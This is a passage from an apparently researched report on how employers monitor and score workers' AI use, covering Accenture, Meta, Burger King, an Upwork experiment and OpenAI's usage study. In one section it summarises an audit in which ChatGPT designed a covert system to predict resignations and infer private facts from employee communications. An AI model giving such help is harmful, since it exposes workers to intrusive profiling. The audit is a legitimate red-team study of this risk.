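Health may be easier to infer than personality, at least when the conversation is about health. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 artificial conversations to avoid using real people's distress. They gave profiles from a large US health survey to a model playing a person who hasn't been feeling like themselves. They told it to chat casually, treat personal details as private and be vague about anything too sensitive. A second model played the chatbot without seeing the profile. A third read the finished conversation and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, from age and occupation to whether they had received counselling.

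In a typical conversation, the third model found evidence for about nine of the 21 facts, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of those. It therefore recovered 33% of a profile, or 41% when allowed three guesses per fact. In all but one of the 240 conversations, it correctly guessed at least one sensitive mental health fact within three tries. The conversations were short, averaging 12 user messages, and their length made little difference to how many facts the model recovered. The model did no better with severely distressed people than with others.

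Wang and colleagues compared the artificial conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both contained about nine of the 21 facts on average, but not the same ones. Depression level came up in 86% of the artificial conversations and 27% of the real ones, while age and gender came up much more often in the real ones. The study therefore probably overstates how easily software could infer someone's mental health from a chat, and understates what it could learn about the rest of their life. Mental health was also likely easier to infer because the text came from a model that had been given its character's level of distress, not from a real person.

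A worker using a company account is also more likely to mention, while asking for help with a deadline, that she hasn't slept properly for a month than to start a counselling session. None of the 240 conversations tested passing remarks like that.

### Skill

None of these studies tested whether prompts reveal how good someone is at their job. The closest they came was inferring education. For the 212 Indian donors, the model in Zaman and Garimella's study sorted people into three levels of schooling, the highest being a degree or more, with an F1 score of 0.78. The donors were online crowd workers, younger and more used to technology than most Indians. If most had degrees, a program that always answered "graduate" would also have scored well. Education is also a poor measure of skill, and employers usually have it on file.

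A language model can also rate the prompts themselves, as one did at the Chinese medical-device company. Its agreement with human readers there shows that a model can sort prompts much as a person would, but not that people who write clear prompts do better work.

Validating a skill score would mean comparing it with a separate measure of the same people's work, such as how many errors they make or how they do on a supervised test. The score may well do poorly in that comparison, because a log records what a worker asked but not what she already knew. An expert who hands a dull task to an assistant can type the same words as a beginner who can't do it, and a colleague who struggles with the formula on his own leaves no record at all. A reader can infer from the payroll clerk's question about her lookup formula that she got stuck once, on one function, but can infer little about how well she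 runs the payroll. Some employers count how often staff use AI, but that measure has the same problem.

### Who is planning to leave

Sometimes a worker states her plans in a prompt. If she asks an assistant to draft her resignation letter, a reader doesn't need a model to infer that she plans to leave. The reader still has to know whether the request is about her own job. A payroll clerk, for example, may ask about notice periods and final pay because she handles leavers.

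In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, ChatGPT specified a covert product that was meant to predict resignations from indirect signs. It was also meant to estimate stress from irregular hours and late-night activity, and how far employees agreed with management on key issues. Another plain-language request in the same audit was for a system to monitor a company's internal communications. ChatGPT designed one that would take in email, Slack messages and document revision histories. It would look for lasting negative sentiment, a sudden drop in collaboration and "explicit resignation-related phrasing", and send the personnel department a weekly dashboard.

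In the audit, researchers sent ChatGPT 110 requests for help with surveillance between March and May 2026. Sixteen of them asked how to infer private facts about people, such as health, immigration status or financial trouble. One person read every answer and judged that ChatGPT had given substantive help with 11 of the 16 (68.8%). This rate doesn't show how accurate the resulting system would be, since nobody built the employee-profiling product or tried it on a workforce. The researchers had also adjusted the wording of their requests to draw out harmful answers, and they warn that the rates describe only the requests they used.

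Suppose somebody built a classifier to identify workers who plan to leave, and it was right about 80% of leavers and 80% of stayers. In a company of 1,000 workers, 50 of whom plan to leave, it would flag 40 of the leavers and miss 10. It would also wrongly flag 190 of the 950 stayers. The manager would get a list of 230 people, only 40 of whom (17%) plan to leave.

The classifier does poorly even though it is "80% accurate", because there are 19 stayers for every leaver, so the stayers it wrongly flags far outnumber the leavers it correctly flags. Its recall is 0.80 but its precision is only 0.17, which gives an F1 score of 0.29. It classifies 800 of the 1,000 workers correctly, while a program that flagged nobody would classify 950 correctly.

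Someone on the list is more than three times as likely to be leaving as a worker picked at random, so a company might learn something by using it to choose which teams to ask about pay and workload. But a manager who denied training or promotion to people on the list would be wrong about five times in six. Some of those who would have stayed might then start looking for another job, which would make the software seem more accurate than it was.

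Even if the classifier were right about 95% of the workers who were leaving and 95% of those who were staying, about half of the people on its list would be staying. The problem is worse when the employer is looking for something rarer. If five of the 1,000 workers were stealing data, a classifier with the same accuracy would probably flag all or nearly all of them, along with about 50 people who had done nothing wrong.

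## Scoring workers by how they use AI: Accenture, Meta and Burger King

An employer can score workers on their use of AI without reading their prompts, as Accenture did by counting log-ins and Meta did by counting tokens. These counts keep workers' complaints and health problems out of their appraisals, but they are a poor measure of how well people do their jobs. At Meta, counting tokens also led some staff to waste computing power on purpose.

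### Accenture's weekly log-ins

In February 2026 Accenture, a consulting firm with almost 800,000 employees, began recording how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools each week. It warned associate directors and senior managers that they would not be promoted to leadership without "regular adoption" of AI. In an internal email, it said use of its key tools would be a "visible input to talent discussions" for that summer's promotions, according to *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

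The tools included AI Refinery and SynOps, which Accenture built for work with clients. Accenture justified the policy by saying it needed to adopt the latest tools to be its clients' "reinvention partner of choice". Executives at rival firms told the Financial Times that senior managers and partners were harder to persuade to use AI tools than junior staff because they were more attached to established ways of working. The policy makes some sense, since a partner who has never used the tools probably sells AI projects badly.

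The reported staff reactions were hostile. One person unaffected by the policy said they would "quit immediately" if it applied to them. That person and a second criticised the tools, some of which they called "broken slop generators". Two anonymous people can't represent a workforce of that size, but their complaint points to a problem with counting log-ins. A competent manager has good reason to avoid a bad tool, and her low log-in count will then make her look reluctant to learn.

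Accenture exempted staff in 12 European countries, in its division for US federal government contracts and in certain joint ventures. The European exemptions may be partly due to works councils, elected staff bodies that have a legal say over monitoring software in some European countries. Accenture evidently expected to choose leaders in those 12 countries without the log-in data, which makes it harder to argue that the data are necessary elsewhere.

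By October Accenture had the opposite problem with another tool, Claude. Some employees had been spending thousands of dollars on it, according to Hale (2026) in *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude*. *Accenture Workers Face $29 Claude AI Funding Cap* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that the company had decided to pay for only $29 of use a month per employee from its central budget, and that anyone who needed more had to find project or team money. A consultant who wants to go over the allowance now has to explain why to whoever holds the budget, so heavy use draws attention too.

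Other employers have also tied careers to AI use. KPMG, another consulting firm, already tracked how staff used tools such as Microsoft Copilot, and from its 2026 reviews it also assesses how well they have met its AI goals, according to *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026). Ring, Amazon's home-security business, requires everyone who applies for promotion to explain how they use AI in their job, a method that doesn't require usage logs.

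### Meta's token leaderboard

Meta's best-known scoreboard was an unofficial one that an employee built on the company intranet and named "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's model. It tracked the token use of more than 85,000 staff, showed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard", according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). In one 30-day period, total use passed 60 trillion tokens, about 700 million per employee. The top user averaged 281 billion.

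That averages more than 100,000 tokens a second, day and night for a month, which only AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) could use. Munis estimated that the top user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million, at a price of $5 per million tokens. At that price, Accenture's $29 allowance would have covered less than a minute of that person's use.

Some of the use came from employees who left agents running for hours to raise their numbers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. People in the industry call this "tokenmaxxing", though the word also covers the sincere belief that heavier use means better work. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, held something like that belief. He said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive,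 and he advised, "Keep doing it. No limit."

The leaderboard came down in April 2026, two days after the press reported on it. Its makers wrote on the page that they were closing it because someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had removed it "at their discretion" and that the company had not asked them to. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) attributes the closure to worries within Meta about rewarding consumption, but the makers' notice is better evidence of their reasons.

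The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* printed another theory from a long-serving engineer, who suspected that Meta wanted the extra usage because records of real work could help train its next coding model. This is a guess, and it fits poorly with the fact that an employee built the leaderboard without being asked.

Meta still tracked token use after Claudeonomics closed, through a separate, official dashboard aimed at software engineers. According to 龙, in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Meta had also made AI tools compulsory in engineers' work earlier in the year, and its performance system included token use and AI-assisted coding among the hundreds of metrics it tracked. Some staff concluded that high use would earn them a good rating.

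Bosworth tried to correct that impression in an April memo. He warned staff against using AI tools "just for the sake of using them" and said that token use alone did not measure impact, according to the newsletter The State of AI. By June money was also a concern, and The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta was moving to curb employees' AI use as the cost reached billions.

Meta made the change formal at the start of September, when two executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, told engineers in a memo that the company "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". Managers were to look at the quality and speed of work and the complexity of the problems. The executives added that AI agents now assisted with 93% of code changes. When use is that widespread, measuring who has adopted AI hardly distinguishes one engineer from another.

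WIRED then obtained Meta's new guidance on performance reviews, which drops "usage of AI" as a criterion and says good results "can be supported by AI or other means". Some employees told the magazine they were relieved (Pearl, 2026, *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*). Meta called the change a clarification. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told WIRED that the company had always judged people on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*), but some employees disagreed.

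Engineers who could see a dashboard and knew that the performance system recorded token use had reason to pad their numbers, whether or not any manager looked at them. That holds even if Clayton is right about how managers reached their ratings.

### The layoff lawsuit

On July 13, 2026, 26 current and former Meta employees sued the company over its decision in May to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Fortune (2026) reported that they allege Meta used AI systems to choose whom to cut, drawing on token-usage dashboards and records of keystrokes and other activity. They also allege that this fell hardest on people who had taken medical, parental or family leave. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, the plaintiffs allege that Meta ranked staff by token use.

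Meta has replied that humans made all of the layoff decisions, according to an analysis on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext. That addresses the claim that software chose whom to lay off, but the people deciding could still have used a ranking of workers by token use. The claims in the suit remain unproven, as the law firm Holland & Hart notes, and the plaintiffs would have to show both that the token counts reached the people making the decisions and that the counts influenced them.

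The theory behind the claim is arithmetically sound. Suppose one engineer uses AI every week she works but takes 12 weeks of parental leave, while another works all year but doesn't use AI for 12 weeks. Each has 40 weeks of use. Unless the employer removes the leave from the calculation, the dashboard shows the same shortfall for both, even though hers is entirely due to leave.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Uber

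Other technology companies retreated in the same months. Amazon retired a dashboard called KiroRank after employees began using AI just to improve their ranking on it, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that maximising token use had raised costs without necessarily making developers more productive. The State of AI reported that Uber and the software company ServiceNow had each spent their whole annual budget for Anthropic's tools within the first few months of 2026.

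Microsoft limited what its engineers could spend on AI, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. Jay Parikh, an executive vice president, warned in an email that divisions would get targets and could face restrictions.

Cost seems to have driven this retreat more than concern for fair appraisal. Companies pay for the tokens their staff use, so padded usage raised their bills. The episode would probably have lasted longer if the employers had counted something free, such as log-ins.

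The retreat is also incomplete. In LeadDev's survey for its 2026 report on AI, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured the impact of AI through token use, while 57% called that an ineffective way to gauge real value. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, kept its figures but replaced its leaderboard with a "usage dashboard" and added automatic checks for runaway agents and sudden jumps in spending.

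Spending limits also turn a high token count from a merit into a problem. In the spring, a Meta engineer who had used few tokens had reason to worry about her review. By the autumn, an Accenture consultant who had used many had to find a project to pay for them. Since this change can happen within months while the quality of the work stays the same, the count does not measure quality.

### Burger King's headsets

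In February 2026, Burger King's parent company said it was testing headsets in 500 US restaurants with an assistant called Patty, which runs on OpenAI's technology. Patty can detect when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share that with managers, according to Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, a report for the Associated Press. It also tells managers when the drinks machine is low on Diet Coke and answers staff questions about how to make menu items. The company planned to offer the wider system, BK Assistant, to all its US restaurants by the end of the year.

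Managers can ask the assistant how their restaurant is doing on friendliness, and the company is working on a way to account for tone of voice, according to The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners*.

News reports conflict on whether Burger King's AI assistant, Patty, scores individual workers. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* describes an assistant that scores workers individually. eWeek's *Burger King’s New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* describes pooled figures that show managers how often staff use polite phrases, with summaries for each location. Burger King's reply to critics supports eWeek's version. The company told the Associated Press that Patty was a coaching tool, that "it's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts", and that the key words were one of many signals about patterns of service.

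That is a reasonable answer if the pool is large enough. But on a quiet shift at a restaurant, one person may take every drive-through order, and if a manager can get the figure for that shift, the pooled score is that person's score. The company could settle the matter by publishing the shortest period and the smallest group for which Patty will give a figure.

The measure has a second weakness that pooling doesn't fix, which is that Patty detects phrases rather than friendliness. A worker who mutters "thank you" through every order would score well, while one who remembers a regular customer's usual order and asks after his dog might not. Staff who know which phrases the headset detects can easily add "please" to each sentence, and the extra words cost no one money, unlike the extra tokens Meta paid for.

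Patty also differs from Accenture's and Meta's tools in that workers ask it questions through the same headset that checks their manners. A log of those questions would show who keeps asking how to build a particular burger, which is closer to evidence of competence than how often they say polite things to customers. The friendliness measure Burger King has described uses what staff say to customers, not what they ask Patty.

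### Why volume is a poor measure of skill

A token count depends heavily on the task. *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (The Star, 2026) reports that asking for a meeting summary may use a few hundred tokens, while asking for the code for a new feature can use tens of thousands. A developer who makes one such coding request can outscore a colleague who has summarised fifty meetings. The payroll clerk who asked about her lookup formula would rank near the bottom of any company-wide table, however well she ran the payroll.

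Even between two people doing the same task, more tokens may mean less skill. Someone who describes a problem vaguely may need ten attempts to get a usable answer that a more precise colleague can get in one, but a token count gives the vaguer person the better score.

Token counts don't show that AI use made an engineer good or that a light user is weak. Defenders of token counts can reply that heavy users are often the strongest engineers, as Bosworth said of his. That may be true of some people at the top of the table, but keen engineers could well be both good and heavy users. The evidence on output is also thin. The Decoder noted in its report on Meta that nobody had offered hard numbers. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), from DORA, a group that researches software teams, endorses an analysis that found the teams with the largest token budgets often delivered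 only slightly more software at ten times the cost.

Some workers also game these scores. Conaway cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Developers ran agents on nonsense projects to stay above the company average, and some reportedly kept their best prompts to themselves so that colleagues couldn't catch up. Ankit Jain, founder of The Hangar, told LeadDev that engineers also use subtler methods, such as asking a model questions they can already answer, splitting work into more turns than it needs, or choosing an expensive reasoning model for a trivial task.

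Managers can't easily tell whether heavy AI use is padding or necessary. Manu Narayan, the chief information officer of GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, asked how anyone would know whether a person was sending a model so much background material to climb the rankings or because the task required it. A count alone doesn't show which, and the same was true at the Chinese medical-device company with the query quota.

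Reading workers' prompts is the obvious way to correct a misleading count of their AI use, so a company that insists on scoring individuals has a reason to start doing it. Workers who complain that token counts are unfair could end up under more intrusive monitoring.

### When usage data can show who needs training

A better argument for counting is that employers can use the data to see who needs help. Conaway accepts part of this argument. A team can't benefit from a tool that nobody opens, and about 30% of developers in DORA's research trusted AI output only a little or not at all. Heavy users may also have found good methods they could teach others. Jain thinks companies went wrong when they let "an onboarding metric be used for performance-management".

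A low count is more useful here than a high one. Suppose the payroll department gets an assistant that can check overtime formulas, and two months later three of its 12 clerks have never logged in. The manager knows those three can't have learned to use it, but not why they never logged in. One may never have been shown how. Another may have tried a similar tool, caught it making up a tax code, and gone back to the manual. The third may use AI all day through a personal account, or hide her use because she expects colleagues to think less of her for it. Training would help the first clerk, might help the second and would waste the third one's time.

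So the data can show whom to ask, provided the job includes tasks that the tool does well, the manager follows up with a conversation, and a low count carries no penalty. Once clerks know that the count affects promotion, those who most need help have the strongest reason to log in every Monday and close the window, which takes them off the list of people to train. Accenture's policy had this flaw. It may well have got more senior managers to open the tools, but after February their log-ins no longer reliably showed which of them needed teaching.

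Conaway would go further and count by team, application or type of use, arguing that individual scores do harm. Team counts would still help managers plan training. If the payroll team hardly uses the assistant, its manager can offer all 12 clerks a session and let the experienced ones skip it. He wouldn't know which three had never logged in, but he could still ask everyone what they found difficult.

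## How workers behave when their AI use is visible: the Upwork experiment

Workers who expect a reward for using AI have a reason to inflate their usage counts, as some did at Meta, but those who think relying on AI makes them look weak have a reason to use it less, even when it would help them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tests this second possibility with an experiment on Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers. Workers took the AI's advice less often and made more mistakes when someone who influenced re-hiring could see how much they relied on it.

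### The job

In July 2025 David Almog, a researcher at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, hired 450 US freelancers for a 30-minute job that paid $10. All had experience of similar work, such as labelling or entering data. Each worker chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven, for each of 50 blurred images. An AI program then recommended a category. If the two answers differed, the worker could keep her own or switch to the program's. Almog told the workers, accurately, that the program was right 85% of the time, and warned them that it could misclassify images that people find easy.

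He also told them that 30% would get an invitation to repeat the job for $20, and that an HR specialist's feedback would guide the choice. The specialist, whom Almog also hired on Upwork, gave each anonymous worker a score from 0 to 100. The chance of an invitation rose with the score, from 22% at the bottom to 40% at the top.

Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups of about 150. For the first group, the specialist saw only the percentage of final answers that were correct. For the second, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. The third group had the same terms as the second, but Almog also told these workers he had assured the specialist that every candidate had a strong record on Upwork.

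All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had been told to favour whoever was likely to be most accurate in another round of the same job with the same AI. Under those instructions, no worker had a reason to avoid the AI's help.

### Fewer switches, more mistakes

The second and third groups behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them and compared them with the first.

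| | Reliance on AI hidden | Reliance on AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Over 50 images, that is about two fewer switches and one or two more mistakes per person. The difference in accuracy before workers saw the AI's recommendation could be due to chance, but the differences in switching and final accuracy are very unlikely to be.

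Workers whose AI use was visible used it less, but they were no better than chance at choosing which extra advice to reject. In a simulation, Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden. Those workers' average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the visible workers gained. The visible workers also spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, without getting more of them right.

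Almog expected his reassurance about the workers' records to reduce the effect, but it made no measurable difference. Some workers said afterwards that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, so they had tried to meet them by using less AI.

### Workers as evaluators

Almog then re-hired 135 of the workers. The 93 whose own reliance on AI had been visible each scored 20 other returning workers, whose accuracy and reliance on AI they could see. Each evaluator would later work with a partner and earn 25 cents for each of the partner's correct answers. A high score made a worker more likely to become the partner, so evaluators had a financial incentive to consider only accuracy.

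The evaluators still marked workers down for using AI. One extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about one point, while one extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three additional switches therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Reliance clearly affected the scores given by 70 evaluators, 69 of whom penalised it.

An evaluator could justify a small penalty for switching, because if two workers finish with the same accuracy, the one who switched less often is probably better at the task without AI. But the next job came with the same AI, so skill without it mattered much less than the ability to use it well.

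In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below the AI's accuracy, here 0.85. If she expects a penalty for relying on AI, she should switch only when her confidence is below 0.85 − λ, where λ (lambda) is the size of that penalty in units of accuracy. If λ is 0.36, as the evaluators' scores imply, the threshold falls to 0.49. A worker who is 60% sure that a blurred image shows a dog will then keep "dog" when the AI recommends "bear", although "bear" is more likely to be right.

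If an employer rewards AI use, λ in the model is negative and the threshold rises above 0.85, so a worker who is 90% sure of a good answer may give it up for a worse one. In the model, accuracy is highest when the evaluator ignores reliance on AI.

### What workers feared

Almog let each worker choose a sentence for the public feedback on their Upwork profile, to find out what workers thought heavy AI use would suggest about them. The sentence could praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. In the first group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% in the other two groups, where workers expected the feedback to state whether they had used AI more than average.

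That exercise is weaker evidence than the labelling results, because Almog had reminded the second and third groups that heavy reliance might worry future employers and that the sentence could help with this. The reminder may have prompted the worry in some people. Even so, effort remained the most popular choice.

Fear of losing work doesn't fully explain the behavior either. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports a companion experiment that recruited 220 people for the same kind of task and paid a bonus based only on accuracy. Everyone had to join a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew that the caller would also compare their AI use with the average. The comparison had no consequences, but participants who expected it used the AI's answers 4.5 percentage points less often and were 2.7 percentage points less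 accurate. The effect was stronger among participants from ethnic minorities, a difference that did not appear on Upwork.

### From labels to chat logs

Almog's program recommended one label out of 16 and had a known error rate, unlike a chat assistant. If the payroll clerk asks a chat assistant how a lookup formula works and then writes her own, it is hard to say how much she relied on AI, and an employer can't determine that by counting her messages.

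The job also lasted only half an hour. The effect stayed steady across the 50 images, but an employee who has worked for the same manager for years may learn that the manager doesn't mind AI use. Almog meant his reassurance to imitate a longer relationship, but one sentence about a stranger's opinion does that poorly.

The specialist saw usage data but not the conversations. Workers might be more cautious if their conversations were visible, since these would reveal the clerk's planned complaint as well as her trouble with spreadsheets. Visible conversations could also help her, because a fair reader would see that she asked a precise question and caught an error in the reply. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

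Almog thinks he probably underestimated the effect, because his instructions removed any doubt about what the evaluator wanted. His argument is convincing for jobs with vague standards, but less so for a company such as Accenture, which told senior staff that using AI would count in their favour.

### What older monitoring does to workers

Research on electronic performance monitoring covers real workplaces and longer periods. Two research groups have done *meta-analyses*, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate.

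In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) pooled 73 groups totalling 17,512 people. They compared monitored people with unmonitored ones and, in a second analysis, milder with more intrusive monitoring. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 groups from 63 studies, including experiments, surveys and comparisons between workplaces.

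The table gives average correlations between monitoring and each outcome. The brackets show the range in which the true average plausibly lies.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
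| Misconduct | No estimate | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

Misconduct here means things like wasting time online or breaking workplace rules, as reported by the workers themselves or their colleagues.

Neither team found a reliable gain in overall performance, though Ravid and colleagues found a small gain of 0.11 for core tasks alone. According to *Staff monitoring*, a column in the Tanzanian newspaper Mwanaspoti, their larger 2022 analysis of more than 23,000 participants found no evidence that monitoring improves work, and found more stress however open or intrusive the monitoring was.

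Monitoring has a small effect on stress, accounting for between 1% and 4% of the differences between people. Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects could add up because many employees are monitored for hours a day over many years. But workers might also get used to it, which Ravid and colleagues list as an open question.

It is also uncertain how much of the stress comes from monitoring. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.16 in workplaces and zero in laboratories. They suspect that laboratory studies understate the harm, because a student making paper planes has no salary at stake. But most of the workplace studies come from call centres, which may monitor heavily and also be stressful for other reasons, such as angry customers. The misconduct result has a similar problem, because employers may watch staff more closely where they already suspect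 wrongdoing.

Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier, long before workers typed their worries into chatbots at work. The older research is therefore more useful as evidence against the claim that watching people makes them work better than as a guide to how they react when their prompts are stored.

### Coaching and punishment

The effects of monitoring seem to depend partly on why workers think the employer is doing it. In Ravid and colleagues' data, performance on core tasks was slightly better under monitoring for appraisal (0.08) and somewhat better still under monitoring for safety or record-keeping (about 0.2). Monitoring without a stated purpose had no reliable effect (−0.05). Workers' attitudes were worse under appraisal (−0.20) and seemed better under coaching (0.20), but only three studies covered coaching and the true figure could be negative.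 None of the three measured stress. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* notes that monitoring tends to damage job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish.

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, compared monitoring by AI with monitoring by people. In one of their four experiments, 157 students invented theme park attractions during a video call. Some believed a research assistant was watching, and others believed an AI was, although the researchers controlled the "AI" account. Partway through, the watcher told every group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Students who believed an AI was watching then thought of 6.1 attractions each, compared with 8.4 for the others. One student complained that people were "just trying to think of ideas and the AI monitor went off". The gap was smaller but remained when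 the researchers repeated the test with 117 people and made the two kinds of watcher more alike.

In another experiment, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone while a person or an algorithm analysed some of their calls. People felt they had less freedom under the algorithm than under a person when the stated purpose was to evaluate them, but not when it was to give them feedback for their development. Their intention to quit because of the algorithm was also lower when the purpose was feedback, at 4.3 compared with 5.2 on a seven-point scale.

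These participants were imagining a job, and nothing later gave them reason to doubt the stated purpose. A real employer can say a tool is for coaching and then use its records to justify firing someone. Burger King describes Patty, the assistant in its headsets, as a coaching tool, and its staff will probably judge that claim by how managers use the figures.

Feedback from the software may not help either. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was more strongly linked to stress when the system gave workers feedback (0.27) than when it didn't (−0.02). They suggest that workers may not find automatic feedback useful. But the difference may have little to do with feedback, because all of the studies without it took place in laboratories, where monitoring had no effect on stress, and three of the four with it took place in workplaces.

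*The algorithmic management paradox* (Lu, 2026), a review of 41 sources, offers as a proposition to test that good results depend on monitoring being meant to help workers develop, on workers keeping real control over their methods, and on their being able to get an explanation and challenge a decision before a human.

### Hiding useful methods

Workers who feel watched may also hide things they do well. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, in China, using a field experiment and observers who joined the workforce. According to Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014), which summarises his research, employees who feel exposed hide whatever departs from the norm to avoid having to explain it, and sometimes stop experimenting.

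The same could happen with AI. Suppose the payroll clerk finds that an assistant can check a month of overtime in ten minutes instead of a morning. If she expects her manager to ask why she didn't do it by hand, or to fill the free time with more work, she may not tell anyone. Her 11 colleagues will then keep checking by hand.

There is some evidence that people conceal their use of AI. Almog cites an experiment by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their AI use in a university survey, where little was at stake. He also cites research by Reif, Larrick and Soll, who found that people judge colleagues who use AI more harshly, and a study in which physicians rated fellow doctors who relied on generative AI as having weaker clinical skills.

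His own experiment produced another example almost by accident. The university's ethics committee worried that mentioning workers' AI use in public feedback could harm them, so he asked those affected whether they wanted it there. About 30% asked him to remove it, and he left it out for everyone.

All of these people were reacting to someone learning that they had used AI. These studies didn't test whether a worker drops a question because her employer will store its text. Almog's workers couldn't hide their switches, so they could look less dependent only by refusing the AI's help. An office worker could instead ask the same question on her own phone. Harmonic Security found that employees did most of their AI work through personal accounts, which may partly reflect this, though convenience could also explain it.

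### Padding and hiding in the same log

An employer can create both incentives at once. Suppose the clerk's company counts log-ins towards promotion and also lets managers read prompts. Her safest course is to ask the company's assistant for plenty of meeting summaries and polite emails, and to use her phone to get help with the lookup formula. The log would then show that she uses the assistant often, but not that she needed help with the formula.

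A clerk who has never thought about who reads the log would ask about formulas in it every week and look less able than a colleague who knows the same amount but avoids asking there. If the company ranked its clerks by what they typed, it would reward those who had worked out how the monitoring operates. Telling everyone about the monitoring would be fairer to the first clerk, but it would also give all 12 clerks a reason to keep their hardest questions out of the log.

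## What vendors learn about workers: OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, and chats in court

A payroll clerk who asks an AI assistant her hardest questions on her own phone keeps them from her employer, but the vendor still receives them. In July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. OpenAI has since sorted samples of those messages by topic and compared them with what it could learn about the senders' jobs.

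The best-documented example is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Six of its seven authors worked at OpenAI, and the seventh, David Deming, is an economist at Harvard.

### Sorting messages without reading them

The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from personal accounts, free and paid, and took one message from each. They left out users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, users who said they were under 18, and conversations users had deleted.

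A language model called Privacy Filter first removed personal details from the messages. Other models then labelled each message by whether it was likely to be for work, what it was about, and whether the user was asking, doing or expressing something, the same three categories that Gong and colleagues used on the Chinese company's queries. They also matched each message to one of 332 work activities in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. The models' input included the ten messages before it, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear by itself. The researchers saw only the labels.

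OpenAI's instructions to the model gave "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a message that is likely to be for work, and "does ice reduce pimples?" as one that isn't. The model would therefore probably label the clerk's question about complaining as work and her question about the numb hand as private. Such coarse labels wouldn't reveal her grievance, but the model would have had to process it to assign the label, and OpenAI could have asked the model for more detail.

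Daily work messages more than tripled in the year to June 2025, to 716 million, but their share of all messages fell from 47% to 27%. About 40% of work messages were writing requests. Of all writing requests, work-related or not, about two-thirds were to edit, translate or summarise text supplied by the user. Many workers must therefore be giving OpenAI emails and documents that colleagues or customers wrote.

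The models labelled the messages without information on the users' education or occupation. Deming wrote in his newsletter, Forklightning, that this information would probably have made the labels more accurate.

### Matching chats to jobs

The researchers then compared the labels for about 130,000 users with employment data from publicly available sources. The data covered each person's industry, occupation, seniority, company size and highest degree.

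An outside company held these records, and the matching took place in a *data clean room*, a restricted computing environment where two organisations can run agreed calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. Six of the authors, and then the outside company, had to approve each query. Each result had to cover at least 100 users. If the sample had included 99 anaesthesiologists, the researchers could have seen them only as part of a larger group, such as medical professionals. The outside company deleted the employment data when the study ended.

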